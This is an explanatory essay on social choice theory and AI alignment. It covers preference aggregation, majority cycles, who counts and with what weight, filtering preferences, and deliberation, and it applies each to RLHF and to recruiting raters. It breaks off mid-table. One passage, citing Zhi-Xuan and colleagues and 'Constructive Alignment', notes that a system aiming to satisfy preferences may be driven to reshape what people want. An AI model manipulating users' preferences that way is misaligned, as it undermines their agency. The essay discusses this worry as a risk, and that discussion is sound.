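# Social choice theory and the aggregation of many people's values

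## The problem of combining many people's preferences

Social choice theory studies how a group of people can reach one decision or ranking of options when its members disagree. The inputs may be votes, preferences, judgments about facts or measures of welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes the field as a cluster of models and results used in economics, political science, philosophy, mathematics and computer science. Social choice theorists typically write down requirements that a reasonable procedure should meet, such as treating all voters alike, and then prove which procedures meet them or, in some cases, that none does.

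Elections, juries and committees have always had to combine many people's preferences into one decision, and developers of artificial intelligence now have to as well. A company that trains one AI system for many users has to decide how the system behaves when those users disagree. Its decision combines their preferences in some way, even if nobody at the company chose the method deliberately.

### One assistant and 100 people

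Suppose that 100 people share an AI assistant and must decide how it should respond to contested moral questions, for instance whether eating meat is wrong. It could give its own verdict (A), set out the main views (B) or decline to answer (C). The 100 people rank these as follows:

| Number of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | C |
| 35 | C | B | A |
| 25 | B | C | A |

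A, B and C are the *alternatives*. Each row of the table shows a *preference ordering*, which is one person's complete and transitive ranking of the alternatives. Complete means the person can compare any two alternatives, with ties allowed. Transitive means a person who ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. The *profile* is the list of all 100 orderings, one per person. An *aggregation rule* is a function that gives a collective result for each profile. The result is a winner if the rule is a voting rule, and a ranking if it is a social welfare function.

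A rule must give a result for each profile because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains, the search for a rule begins before anybody knows what the preferences are. Even three voters who each choose between two alternatives can produce 8 different profiles. If the result for each profile may be either alternative or a tie, there are 3^8 = 6,561 possible rules. Most of them are absurd, so theorists impose conditions to exclude those.

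One of the mildest is the *Pareto condition*, which requires the group to rank x above y if everyone prefers x to y. It doesn't determine the ranking of any pair in the table, because the 100 people are not unanimous about any of them. Now add a fourth response, D, in which the assistant scolds the user for asking, and suppose all 100 people rank it below B. The condition then requires the group to rank B above D, but it still doesn't determine where A and C rank.

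Majority voting on pairs of alternatives produces a winner here. Sixty people prefer B to A (the 35 and the 25), against 40 who prefer A. Sixty-five prefer B to C (the 40 and the 25), against 35 who prefer C. This makes B the *Condorcet winner*, an alternative that beats every other in pairwise majority votes. Yet only 25 people rank B first. If each person had voted only for their favourite, A would have won with 40 votes, although the other 60 people rank it last.

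The alternatives can be placed on a line in the order A, B, C, from the response that commits the assistant most to the one that commits it least. Preferences are *single-peaked* if, on each side of a person's favourite, that person likes alternatives less the further away they are. With three alternatives, this means that nobody ranks the middle one last. Nobody in the table ranks B last, so these preferences are single-peaked. The Scottish economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that single-peaked preferences rule out the kind of problem described below. With an odd number of voters, the median voter's favourite is a Condorcet winner.

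If the 100 people are lined up by their favourites, with 40 at A, then 25 at B, then 35 at C, the two in the middle, the 50th and the 51st, both favour B. Against A, B gets the votes of everyone who favours B or C. Against C, it gets the votes of everyone who favours A or B. Each of these groups includes both middle people and everyone on one side of them, so each is a majority.

All of this uses *ordinal information*, which is information about which alternative a person prefers. *Cardinal information* also includes how strongly they prefer it. We can't tell from the table whether the 40 people who want a verdict want it badly or would hardly notice the difference.

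### When majorities go round in a circle

Single-peakedness is an assumption about people's preferences, and it may be false. Somebody might think that the assistant should stay out of moral questions (C), but that if it does speak, it should commit to a view (A), because surveying the main views (B) is evasive. That person ranks C first, A second and B last. This ranking is not single-peaked on the line A, B, C, because it puts the middle option last.

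Suppose that such people make up a third of a group of 99. One third ranks A above B above C, another ranks B above C above A, and the last ranks C above A above B. Then 66 people prefer A to B, 66 prefer B to C, and 66 prefer C to A. The majority's preferences run in a circle, even though each person's ranking is coherent. This is called a *majority cycle*. There is no Condorcet winner, because whichever response the group adopts, two thirds of its members would prefer the same alternative.

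Rearranging the line does not help. Each of the three alternatives comes last for one of the groups, so whichever one goes in the middle, 33 people will rank it last.

A cycle needs at least three alternatives. With two, the case for majority rule is very strong, because Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule that meets four modest requirements of fairness and responsiveness. Most of the theory deals with choices among three or more alternatives.

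### What the rule is for

B wins the majority comparisons in the 100-person example. Whether the group should adopt B depends on what it wants from a rule, and it could want at least three things.

A group may want a fair voting procedure, in which case its main concerns are that everyone's ballot counts equally and that people can accept the result even when they lose. Rankings are a natural input here, since every voter has to be able to fill in a ballot and every scrutineer has to be able to count it.

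The group may instead want to evaluate social welfare, judging which response would be best for the 100 people taken together. Rankings seem to give too little information for this. Suppose that each of the 40 supporters of A would gain 10 units of welfare from having A instead of B, while each of the other 60 would lose 1 unit. The gains total 400 and the losses 60, so a planner who adds up welfare will choose A even though the majority prefers B. This assumes that one person's unit means the same as another's. Kenneth Arrow, the American economist whose work founded the modern field, held that such comparisons between people have no meaning. Amartya Sen, its other leading figure, replied that a planner may need them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the restriction to rankings is easier to defend for a voting method than for a method of evaluating social welfare.

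The group may also want to estimate what is true. If the question were which response leaves users with the fewest mistaken beliefs, each ranking would be evidence about the answer, good or bad. It would make sense to give more weight to reliable people and less to 40 people who all took their opinion from the same newspaper column. Condorcet's jury theorem shows that a large majority can be very good evidence if the voters are sufficiently competent and independent, conditions that don't depend on what the voters want.

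Real decisions mix these purposes. McLean (2019), in *Precursors to Public Choice*, gives the example of a hiring committee whose members all want the best person for the job but disagree about which qualities matter. He concludes that asking for the best electoral system is an incomplete question unless people say what the system is for. The same applies to the assistant, because the 100 rankings look identical whichever purpose the group has in mind. The group therefore has to state its purpose separately.

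### A short history

Scholars have forgotten and rediscovered this subject several times. McLean starts with Pliny the Younger, who around the year 105 described a debate in the Roman Senate over whether to acquit, banish or execute the freedmen of a man found dead. Pliny led the largest group, which favored acquittal but lacked a majority, so he argued for a three-way vote that the largest group would win. He got the three-way vote, but the leader of those who favored execution then moved his followers to the banishment side, which won. On the plausible assumption that preferences were single-peaked, banishment was also the Condorcet winner, much as B is above.

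Two medieval churchmen designed voting systems. Ramon Llull, a mathematician and missionary from Mallorca, wrote three texts on elections in the late thirteenth century. Drton, Hägele and colleagues note in *The Augsburg Web Edition of Llull's Electoral Writings* that he built his systems on comparing candidates two at a time. In his novel *Blanquerna*, nuns choosing an abbess from nine candidates work through all 36 pairs. In 1434, Nicholas of Cusa, or Cusanus, proposed a different scheme for electing the Holy Roman Emperor, in which each elector gives 1 point to the lowest-ranked candidate, 2 to the next, and so on. According to an old editorial note, Cusanus copied Llull, but Hägele and Pukelsheim conclude that Cusanus could fairly claim the scheme as his own.

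Llull and Cusanus also disagreed about what voting is, according to McLean, Lorrey and Colomer's *Social Choice in Medieval Europe*. Llull thought of electors as imperfect judges of God's will who could pool their judgments into a more reliable one. Cusanus was dealing with princes who had territories to protect, so he expected them to vote in their own interests, and he wanted the ballot to be secret.

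In 1770 the French engineer Jean-Charles de Borda presented the points scheme anew to the Royal Academy of Sciences, which printed his paper in 1784. Under this scheme, now called the *Borda count*, each voter gives an alternative one point for every alternative they rank below it. In the 100-person example, B scores 125, C 95 and A 80. The academy's secretary, the Marquis de Condorcet, disliked both Borda and the rule. His own *Essay* of 1785 recommended majority votes on pairs, but it also reported the cycle, which is a problem for that method.

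Three years later Condorcet produced an example with 81 voters and three candidates, Peter, Paul and Jack. Peter beats Paul by 41 to 40 and Jack by 60 to 21, so he is the Condorcet winner. But Paul beats Jack by more, 69 to 12, so the Borda count puts Paul ahead of Peter by 109 points to 101. Condorcet objected that Jack has no bearing on whether Peter is better than Paul. Modern theorists call the requirement behind his objection *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, meaning that the collective ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank x and y. A defender of Borda can answer that the size of Paul's win over Jack gives some information about Paul's support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* lists present-day philosophers and mathematicians on both sides.

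Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, rediscovered much of this in three pamphlets between 1873 and 1876, prompted by elections and building plans at his Oxford college. He introduced the word "cycle" and proposed breaking cycles by counting how many votes would have to change before each alternative could beat all the others. He seems to have worked independently. When Black visited the college library in the late 1940s, the pages of the volume containing Borda's paper were still uncut.

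These writers each studied how a particular procedure behaves. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), Arrow instead started with a short list of conditions and asked which procedures satisfy them. He proved that for three or more alternatives, no rule based on rankings satisfies them all. In 1970, Sen expanded the information a rule may use to include comparisons of welfare between people, and showed that even the Pareto condition can conflict with individual rights.

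Computer scientists then brought their own questions. In 1989 Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick showed that computing the winner under Dodgson's rule can be very hard. Computational social choice has had a regular workshop since 2006. Its connection to AI training is more recent and grew out of methods from about 2017 for learning from human comparisons.

### Where an AI developer aggregates

The best known of those methods is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People look at pairs of outputs from a language model and mark the one they prefer in each pair. The developer uses these comparisons to fit a *reward model*, a function that scores each possible output, and then trains the language model to produce outputs that score highly.

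Aggregation happens in the middle step, where it is easy to miss. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) points out that the standard method assumes everybody's comparisons reflect a single true scoring function, apart from some noise. If the 100 people above supplied the comparisons, the reward model would give A, B and C one score each, and the developer would have made a group decision without choosing a rule for it. The paper argues that the developer should choose the rule openly, for example by having several people rank the same outputs and combining the rankings before fitting the reward model.

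Training an AI on written principles raises two more aggregation problems. An *AI constitution* is a written set of principles used to train or guide an AI system. In the original version of the method, a model repeatedly drew a principle from the list and revised its own answer to fit it, and a model also compared pairs of answers using the principles. The first problem is that people with different values have to agree on the text. The second is that the principles can conflict in a given case. For example, a principle of candour may favour one answer while a principle of respect for disagreement favours another. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that one could treat the principles as the voters. They also quote the method's inventors, who admitted that they had put together the first list in a "fairly ad-hoc way".

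A developer can also wait to combine people's preferences until the system is in use. In one design that Conitzer and colleagues sketch, the system generates many candidate responses to a user's prompt, predicts how a representative sample of people would rate each one, and returns the winner under some voting rule. The rule would be explicit and easy to change, but every answer would depend on how well the system predicts people's opinions without asking them.

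In all these places, the developer has to define the alternatives, which were already given in the 100-person example. They could be complete settings of the model's parameters, but no one could rank those. They could be probabilities of giving each response, so that the assistant sometimes gives a verdict and sometimes sets out the main views. Most developers who use RLHF ask people to choose among a few responses to one prompt. Raters can manage this, but it leaves open how their preferences among responses about eating meat should apply to a question about euthanasia that none of them saw.

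## Deciding who counts and with what weight

The 100-person example assumed that these were the right 100 people. Suppose we leave out the 40 who want the assistant to give its own verdict (A). Of the remaining 60, 35 prefer declining to answer (C) to setting out the main views (B), 25 prefer B to C, and all 60 prefer C to A. The Condorcet winner changes from B to C. If we instead leave out the 35 supporters of C, A wins by 40 votes to 25 against either alternative. Whoever draws up the list of members therefore has a great deal of power over the result, even when everyone's rankings and the rule stay the same.

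### Why a vote cannot settle membership

A group could vote on its own membership. Suppose people vote for whichever membership leads to the response they like better. If all 100 vote on whether to exclude the 40, they refuse by 65 to 35, because 65 of them prefer B to C. If the other 60 vote on whether to admit the 40, they also refuse, by 35 to 25, because most of them prefer C. Each group votes to keep its current membership, so the votes don't settle which group should have been voting.

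Political theorists call this the *boundary problem*, a name from a 1983 paper by Frederick Whelan. He argued that a vote on who may vote needs its own list of voters, that a vote on that list needs another, and so on. He concluded that democratic theory can't resolve disputes about boundaries.

There are plenty of disputes about who should have a vote. The Good Friday Agreement on Northern Ireland went to referendums in Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland, while the government in London acted for the people of Great Britain. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius points out in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* that an old-style Unionist would have wanted a different electorate, perhaps the whole United Kingdom, and that an Irish nationalist would have called that electorate arbitrary. Both could be sincere democrats. When Stockholm held a referendum on congestion charges,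 commuters from the surrounding suburbs had no vote.

Arrhenius rejects Whelan's conclusion in an earlier paper, *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (2004). He replies that we don't need a prior vote to find out whom a decision affects. We can use a theory of people's interests and an analysis of the consequences, just as utilitarians can define well-being without using the utilitarian principle. This stops the regress in principle, but somebody still has to apply the theory, and the people it leaves out will probably dispute the answer.

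For an AI system, the designer decides who counts and with what weight. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, divides this decision into three parts, taken from his 2020 paper: *standing* (who counts), *measurement* (how the designer finds out what they value) and *aggregation* (how the designer combines the results). An election gives standing to eligible voters and measures their values by their ballots. A market measures values by spending, so the rich count for more. Baum argues that designers can't settle these three matters by appealing to society's values, because those values don't exist until the three matters are settled.

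### Everyone affected, or everyone subject

*Who Should Decide?* (2024) names two main solutions to the boundary problem. According to the *all-affected principle*, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. According to the *all-subjected principle*, everyone the decision binds should have a say.

The two lead to different answers for the shared assistant. Its policy on moral questions binds only its users, in that they have to live with its replies. But if it tells millions of people that eating meat is wrong, it may also affect a livestock farmer who has never used it.

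The all-subjected principle is closer to existing law, and Baum notes that women's suffrage follows from it. However, it can exclude people whom a decision greatly harms but does not bind. Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) gives the example of a fishing quota that binds only a country's own fishermen but affects everyone who fishes the same waters. Swedish law does not bind Danes, but Arrhenius mentions that they would like a say in how Sweden maintains nuclear plants just across the water from Copenhagen. The principle can also include too many people. Arrhenius spends a week in South Africa every year, and he doubts that having to obey its laws during that week entitles him to vote there.

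The all-affected principle handles these cases better, but it is hard to limit whom it includes. Goodin first considers giving a vote only to people whom the decision *actually* affects. If a town is voting on whether to build a factory, the people downstream will be affected only if the town says yes. Whether they may vote then depends on the result, and the result depends on who votes, so Goodin calls this version incoherent. Including everyone whom some *possible* outcome would affect, compared with the status quo, avoids this circularity. But someone also has to decide which proposals come up for a vote, and almost any proposal could. Goodin concludes that the principle, applied consistently, would mean "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere".

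He accepts that this is impossible in practice and suggests instead a body of international law under which people could claim compensation for what others' decisions do to them. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that Goodin's expansive reading is the only coherent one, and that the principle is then useless for its original purpose of drawing boundaries. Arrhenius would answer that an ideal nobody can fully apply may still help us compare real procedures. That seems right for the clear cases. In Arrhenius's example, Americans vote in a referendum to hold a nuclear test where the wind will carry the fallout into Mexico. A referendum in which Mexicans also vote would be better. The ideal helps much less when millions of people are each affected a little.

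### Votes in proportion to stakes

Some of the trouble comes from treating a say as something people either have or lack. *Democracy and Proportionality* (Brighouse and Fleurbaey 2010) proposes that people's power in any decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. A person's stake is how much the decision affects their interests, understood as human flourishing, and strong feelings alone don't create one. This principle covers both membership and weight, since people with no stake get no power and the millions of distant people whom Goodin would enfranchise get very little.

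Brighouse and Fleurbaey also prove a small theorem about voting with such weights. Let I_i(x) measure how well person *i*'s interests fare under alternative x, and let f be a function that turns this measure into a social value. When the group votes on x against y, person *i* gets a weight equal to the size of the difference between f(I_i(x)) and f(I_i(y)). If people vote for the alternative that is better for them, x wins exactly when its supporters' total weight exceeds its opponents' total weight, which happens exactly when the sum of f(I_i(x)) over all people is greater than the sum of f(I_i(y)). Since the vote always favors the alternative with the higher sum, majority cycles cannot occur.

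The cycle among 99 people shows how this works. Take f to be the measure itself, and suppose that each person's interests fare as follows:

| Group (33 people each) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks A, B, C | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Ranks B, C, A | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Ranks C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 3 |

With equal votes, C beats A by 66 to 33. If the 33 people in the top row have a weight of 10 each and the other 66 have a weight of 2 each, A beats C by 330 to 132. A also beats B, and B beats C, so the weighted votes rank the options A, B, C instead of forming a cycle.

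Brighouse and Fleurbaey let f flatten out as people become better off, so a gain counts for more if it goes to someone who has little. If f is the square root, a rise from 0 to 4 counts as 2, while a rise from 100 to 104 counts as about 0.2.

One objection is that anyone who knew all these numbers could work out the best alternative without holding a vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that we often know roughly how much a decision matters to people without knowing which way they lean. Residents have more at stake in a plan for their own street than people across town do, but only a vote will show whether they want it. The objection still has some force, because the theorem requires a separate weight for every person on every pair of alternatives, in units that mean the same for everyone. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that exact application will often be out of reach and offer the principle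 as a guideline.

### The case for equal votes

The principle of one person, one vote has a simple moral basis. *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision Making* quotes the political scientist Robert Dahl, who started from the judgment that all human beings are of equal worth. Equal votes also avoid arguments about whom a decision affects most, which would give a lot of power to whoever measured the stakes.

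Brighouse and Fleurbaey think that equal respect supports equal votes only when stakes are roughly equal, as they believe is the case in general elections. Where stakes are plainly unequal, equal votes subject the people most concerned to the will of people who hardly care. *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) illustrates this with three people and three proposals. Each proposal matters enormously to one person, who favors it, and very slightly to the other two, who oppose it. All three proposals fail by two to one if votes are equal but pass if votes are weighted by stakes, so weighting gives each person the outcome they want on the proposal that matters most to them.

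Another worry is that people who own more have more at stake, and so would get more voting weight. The political theorists Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca therefore proposed in 2014 to give everyone the same total quantity of voting power, which each person could divide among the decisions that affect them. Someone with property in Australia and the United States could cast a fraction of a vote in each. Angell and Huseby reject this and want each weight to depend only on the decision at hand. They deny that large sums of money amount to strong interests. A few poor people who would lose a site important to their way of life may have more at stake than a billionaire with an investment in it. They concede that some rich people would still have more influence than some poor people.

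None of this supports John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that expertise gives nobody a right to represent other people's interests, and that experts should influence decisions by persuading voters. They allow a possible exception where people have the same interests and differ only in how much they know.

Equal weights seem like the sensible default for a widely used assistant, because on most questions no one can measure how much is at stake for each of millions of users, and users would exaggerate if asked. The case for unequal weights is much stronger when a policy strongly affects an identifiable group. An example is a policy on how the assistant talks to people who are thinking of suicide.

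### People who cannot vote for themselves

Small children, people with severe cognitive disabilities, people not yet born and animals all have interests, but they can't vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey handle most of these cases with a more basic principle, that everyone's interests should be effectively represented in proportion to their stakes. People who can represent themselves do so, and a trustee uses the others' share of power on their behalf.

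Children can acquire rights at set ages. Age is a crude measure of competence, but it carries no stigma, since nearly everyone reaches the threshold eventually. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that until then, at least on the main political issues, the electorate as a whole should act for children, rather than parents casting votes for them. Parents know their child's short-term interests well, they argue, but have no special insight into what will be good for children politically in the long run. They think the case for relying on the electorate is even stronger for future generations. The risk is that voters will put their own interests first.

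Animals are harder to represent, because a trustee cannot ask them anything and they will never grow up to correct the trustee's mistakes. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that dedicated people might speak for animals and small children when developers collect feedback for AI training. That leaves open how much weight an animal's interests should get. Baum mentions a proposal to base that weight on the animal's sophistication.

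Digital minds with values of their own, if there ever are any, would raise a different difficulty because, as Baum observes, creating more of them could be as simple as copying software onto new hardware. Suppose one such mind joins the 100 people and ranks C first, B second and A last. B beats C by 65 to 35 among the humans, so 31 copies are enough to make C the Condorcet winner. Weighting by stakes doesn't solve this, since each copy with interests of its own would have a stake. The copies could share a single vote, but those that have different experiences may come to disagree, and then it is no longer clear why they should share. Baum adds that a single cyberattack could change the values of every copy at once, which he thinks might be a reason to deny them any standing.

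### Choosing members to get a result

There are several defensible answers to the question of who counts, and Baum thinks this is itself a danger. A designer can work out which of them leads to the result they want and then defend it on principle. In the 100-person example, a designer who wanted the assistant to stay out of moral questions would look for a respectable reason to leave out the 40. If most of them happened to be under 18, or to use the free version, the reason would be easy to find. (A designer could also count the people and disregard some of their preferences.)

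Baum points out that designers can change the result by choosing whose values count, by measuring values with loaded questions, or by aggregating them in the manner of gerrymandered electoral districts. Even under fixed rules, outsiders can change the result by changing who is there to be counted. In his most extreme scenario, one country builds a very powerful AI system that will follow the values of all living humans, and a rival country kills the first country's population so that the rival's values prevail. He also argues that past killing already biases such a system. Indigenous peoples, who tend to place more value on nonhumans and on future generations, would make up a larger share of humanity if others had not committed genocide against them.

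The war scenario is remote, but the same logic applies to the milder cases. If only living people have standing, the aggregation rule gives no weight to the victims' objections to being killed, so the killing does not count as wrong under the rule. Baum concludes that judging such manipulation requires an ethical standard that does not come from aggregating people's values.

### Who rates the outputs

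AI developers have mostly decided whose values count by choosing how to recruit raters. Conitzer and colleagues start from the ideal of a *stakeholder population*, meaning everyone the system will affect. If a developer can't ask all of them, it could draw a representative sample, as organizers of citizens' assemblies do, or let stakeholders elect representatives or delegate their say to people they trust. Developers and researchers had instead hired raters through online labor marketplaces such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork, or through data-labeling firms such as Scale AI and Lionbridge. These channels reach people willing to do the work at the going rate, and there is no particular reason to expect them to resemble the system's users, let alone everyone else it affects.

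Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) built *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* to find out how much it matters whose values are counted. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the census in the United Kingdom and the United States, and recorded each person's background and stated preferences. The participants then held 8,011 live conversations, many about values or controversial issues, with 21 language models and rated the responses from 1 to 100. Because each rating is linked to a profile, researchers can recompute the results for any subgroup.

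The groups raised different topics and preferred different models, so the ranking of the 21 models depended on whose ratings were included. PRISM thus shows in real data the same effect as removing the 40 people. Individuals within a group also varied a good deal, so a sample balanced by country, age and sex can still miss important disagreements. PRISM is itself limited because its participants had signed up for paid online studies and nearly all of the conversations were in English.

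Pay may affect who takes part. After running a workshop on public feedback at Berkeley, Dai (2026) reports in *Who is the public?* that a typical academic study offers up to $10 an hour, below the minimum wage in 30 American states. Attendees were unsure how this changes the pool of participants.

Dai distinguishes several groups that researchers might mean by "the public". They might mean users, whose posts and chat transcripts show how people ordinarily use AI. But transcripts reveal little about why someone asked or what happened afterwards, and they exclude people who don't use AI. Researchers might also mean participants in a study or poll, who can answer more detailed questions but in a more artificial setting. Or they might mean anyone who chooses to submit a report. In poll results Dai describes, AI experts and users of Anthropic's model Claude were generally positive about AI, while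 a demographically representative sample of Americans was generally negative. A developer that considers only its users' views will therefore get a more favorable picture than one that asks everyone its products affect.

Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans, who would serve two-year terms after three months of briefing. The council would select three AI constitutions, and developers would have to train a model on one of them to be eligible for federal contracts. Random selection gives every citizen a roughly equal chance of a seat, unlike recruitment through a labor marketplace. But the council could choose only among texts submitted by AI companies, research organizations or petitioners with 100,000 signatures. All its members would also be American, although Frazier expects its choices to spread well beyond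 government contracts, and the developers sell the same models abroad.

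## Deciding which preferences count, and whether people should deliberate first

Even after a group has settled who its members are, some of their preferences may seem unfit to count. Suppose that 21 of the 35 people who want the assistant to decline moral questions (C) never ask it any, and rank C first because they don't want other people to hear certain views. If whoever counts the rankings sets those 21 aside, A beats both B and C by 40 votes to 39, even though 60 of the group's 100 members ranked A last.

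An aggregator who distrusts some preferences can filter them out. The alternative is to have people discuss the question first, so that they can revise their own preferences before the aggregator counts them.

### Preferences an aggregator might leave out

The political theorist Robert Goodin called this kind of filtering *laundering preferences* in a 1986 essay. He defended it partly by arguing that people have preferences about their own preferences. A smoker may want a cigarette and also wish to be free of the craving, so an aggregator who counts only the craving already favors one preference over the other. Critics worry that laundering lets the aggregator decide which desires are a person's real ones. Goodin can answer that the smoker sets the standard and the aggregator only has to ask what it is. But this doesn't help with the 21, who would presumably stand by what they want.

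In 1977, the economist John Harsanyi argued for giving no weight to antisocial preferences, such as those that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice, even if people stood by them. The same people's other preferences would still count. Suppose ten bullies would each gain 3 units of welfare from humiliating someone who would lose 20. Simply adding up welfare would favour the humiliation, since the total gain of 30 exceeds the loss of 20. Harsanyi argued that utilitarians count people's preferences out of goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person can't require anyone to help that person hurt someone else.

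Somebody still has to decide what counts as malice. A man who wants a fraudster punished may be vindictive, or he may care about justice. What looks like envy of the rich may be a complaint about unfairness. Harsanyi could reply that counting everyone equally is itself a moral position, so filtering out malice only applies values that the aggregator already needs. This reply is convincing for bullies but much less so where motives are mixed.

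In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed filtering preferences by whom they concern rather than by how nasty they are. He distinguished *personal* preferences, about what people get themselves, from *external* preferences, about what others get. Suppose the developer can add one feature to the shared assistant. Forty people want a gardening guide and 30 want a chess trainer. The other 30 would use neither, but admire chess players and want them to have the trainer. The trainer wins by 60 to 40, although counting only personal preferences would give the guide a 40 to 30 win. Each chess player's wish in effect counts twice, once through his own vote and once through an admirer's.

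H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, objected that nobody in this example votes twice. Each admirer casts one vote, and throwing those votes out leaves 30 people's preferences uncounted. Dworkin has a better case if the 30 are voting out of contempt for gardeners. The count is the same, but the gardeners now lose because other people think less of them, and a rule meant to treat everyone as an equal shouldn't let that decide the outcome. Hart still seems right about the admirers. Many decent preferences are external, including a parent's concern for a child, and a filter that removed them all would also remove most people's sense of justice.

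*Adaptive preferences* raise a different problem, which is that people may want too little because they have adjusted to what they can get. The philosopher Jon Elster's model in *Sour Grapes* (1983) was the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. If an assistant works badly in someone's language for years, that person may stop wanting to use it, and a survey will then record no unmet demand. Elster argued that if people don't want an option because they couldn't have it, their lack of desire can't justify withholding it. Amartya Sen made a similar point about people in lasting poverty, who may report contentment because they have learned to expect little.

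An outsider who calls someone's contentment an adaptation is overruling that person, who may have grown wiser. Elster replied that whether a desire is an adaptation depends on how it arose, not on what it is for. People who deliberately train themselves to want less are still in charge of their desires, unlike people whose desires shrink without their noticing. But a ballot doesn't record how a voter's desires arose. Sen's approach is more practical because it considers what people are able to do and be, alongside what they say they want.

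The filter that seems mildest replaces people's actual preferences with *informed* ones, the preferences they would have if they knew the relevant facts. Some of the 40 may rank A first only because they think the assistant's verdicts reflect a consensus among philosophers. Correcting that belief seems to leave their values unchanged. But the aggregator has to choose which facts are relevant and then guess how people would respond to them. The filter also can't handle every change in preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences shaped by drift or by an addictive environment are no better informed than the ones they replaced. The best defence of this filter is that the aggregator can test the guess by telling people the facts and asking them again.

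### Whether preferences are the right target at all

These filters all assume that an aggregator should satisfy people's preferences once they have been cleaned up. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject that assumption for AI systems. They argue that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences are evidence of what people care about and shouldn't be the goal. Preferences can also be incomplete, as when someone can't compare two careers, and they change over time. A system that aims to satisfy current preferences may have an incentive to change them into something easier to satisfy. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) develops this worry by arguing that measuring only satisfaction can't distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that has shaped what they want.

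Another part of the case is that the answers developers collect can measure different things. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine that most users say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Those answers may be a fair guide to the users' immediate welfare, but they leave out the copyright holders and what the users think is right overall. Raters who judge whether an output is harmful are applying a standard rather than reporting what they want. If most of them don't notice certain kinds of discrimination, weighting their judgments equally will build that blind spot into the system. The paper suggests that copyright holders might have a veto, and that developers might choose raters from the people most exposed to a given harm.

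Its larger proposal is that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, which the people with a stake in the system would negotiate. A good assistant would admit when it is unsure what someone wants, leave hard choices to that person and refuse to help harm others. This refusal would achieve much of what Harsanyi's filter does, without excluding any preferences from the count.

People may not agree on the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that designers could use norms people *would* agree on, that people who disagree can often use separate systems, and that norms are easier to agree on than a ranking of every possible outcome. Separate systems would settle many disputes, but not one among 100 people who have to share an assistant. Hypothetical agreement has the same weakness as informed preferences, because somebody has to guess what people would accept. The proposal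 gives the group something better to aggregate, judgments about how an assistant should behave, but the group will still need a rule for when those judgments conflict. Most widely deployed systems still assume that following people's preferences means following their values, according to IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich.

### Agreeing on what the question is about

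In 1986, Elster described another hope, that public debate would make people's preferences unanimous, so that no aggregation rule was needed. Hardly anyone expects that of a large group, but single-peaked preferences require much less agreement and are enough to avoid majority cycles. Miller (1992), in *Deliberative democracy and social choice*, argued that discussion tends to produce such preferences. Dryzek and List (2003), in *Social Choice Theory and Deliberative Democracy*, used this idea to reconcile two traditions that many had thought incompatible, one concerned with the paradoxes of voting and the other with the value of public reasoning.

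The argument depends on a distinction in List's *Two Concepts of Agreement* (2002) between agreeing on the answer and agreeing on what the question is about, which is called *meta-agreement*. Suppose a town is choosing between coal, natural gas and wind power. First, discussion leads people to see the choice as a trade-off between cost and the environment. Next, they learn that coal is cheap and dirty, gas is cleaner and more expensive, and wind is the cleanest and most expensive, so they all place the options in that order along a line. Finally, each person ranks options lower the further they are from that person's favourite in either direction. This makes the group's preferences single-peaked, even if people still disagree completely about which option is best.

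Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, reply that meta-agreement is very demanding, perhaps more so than ordinary agreement. They consider three policies on religious schools: a ban, permission for private ones, and public funding. These form a line if everyone judges them by how available they make religious education. But a citizen who cares about the state's control over what such schools teach might want a ban most, public funding next and private schools least, which puts the middle option last. Her preferences fit the line only if she gives up her own way of seeing the question. Ottonelli and Porello conclude that meta-agreement restricts pluralism, although its supporters recommend it for leaving room for disagreement.

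### The evidence from deliberative polls

In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) tested whether discussion has this effect. They used nine Deliberative Polls, which had asked people to rank options on 13 issues. In a Deliberative Poll, organizers interview a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing materials and invite them to discuss the issues over a weekend. Participants talk in randomly assigned small groups with neutral moderators, question panels of experts and policy makers, and then answer the original questions again.

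The researchers measured how close a profile is to being single-peaked by S = m/n, where n is the number of people and m is the largest number of them whose rankings are all single-peaked on the same line. The original 100-person example has S = 1. The cycle among 99 people has S = 66/99, or two thirds, because any line leaves out one of the three groups. With three options and no ties, S can't be lower than that, because the middle of the line can be the option that the fewest people rank last, and at most a third of people will rank that option last. The minimum falls to 1/3 with four options and 2/15 with five. In the researchers' simulations, profiles with a higher S were more likely to have a Condorcet winner.

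Across the 13 issues, S rose by an average of 0.101. The increase depended heavily on how much public attention an issue had already received:

| Earlier public attention | Issues | Average change in S |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Electricity policies (six Texas polls), sharing of tax revenue (New Haven) | +0.141 |
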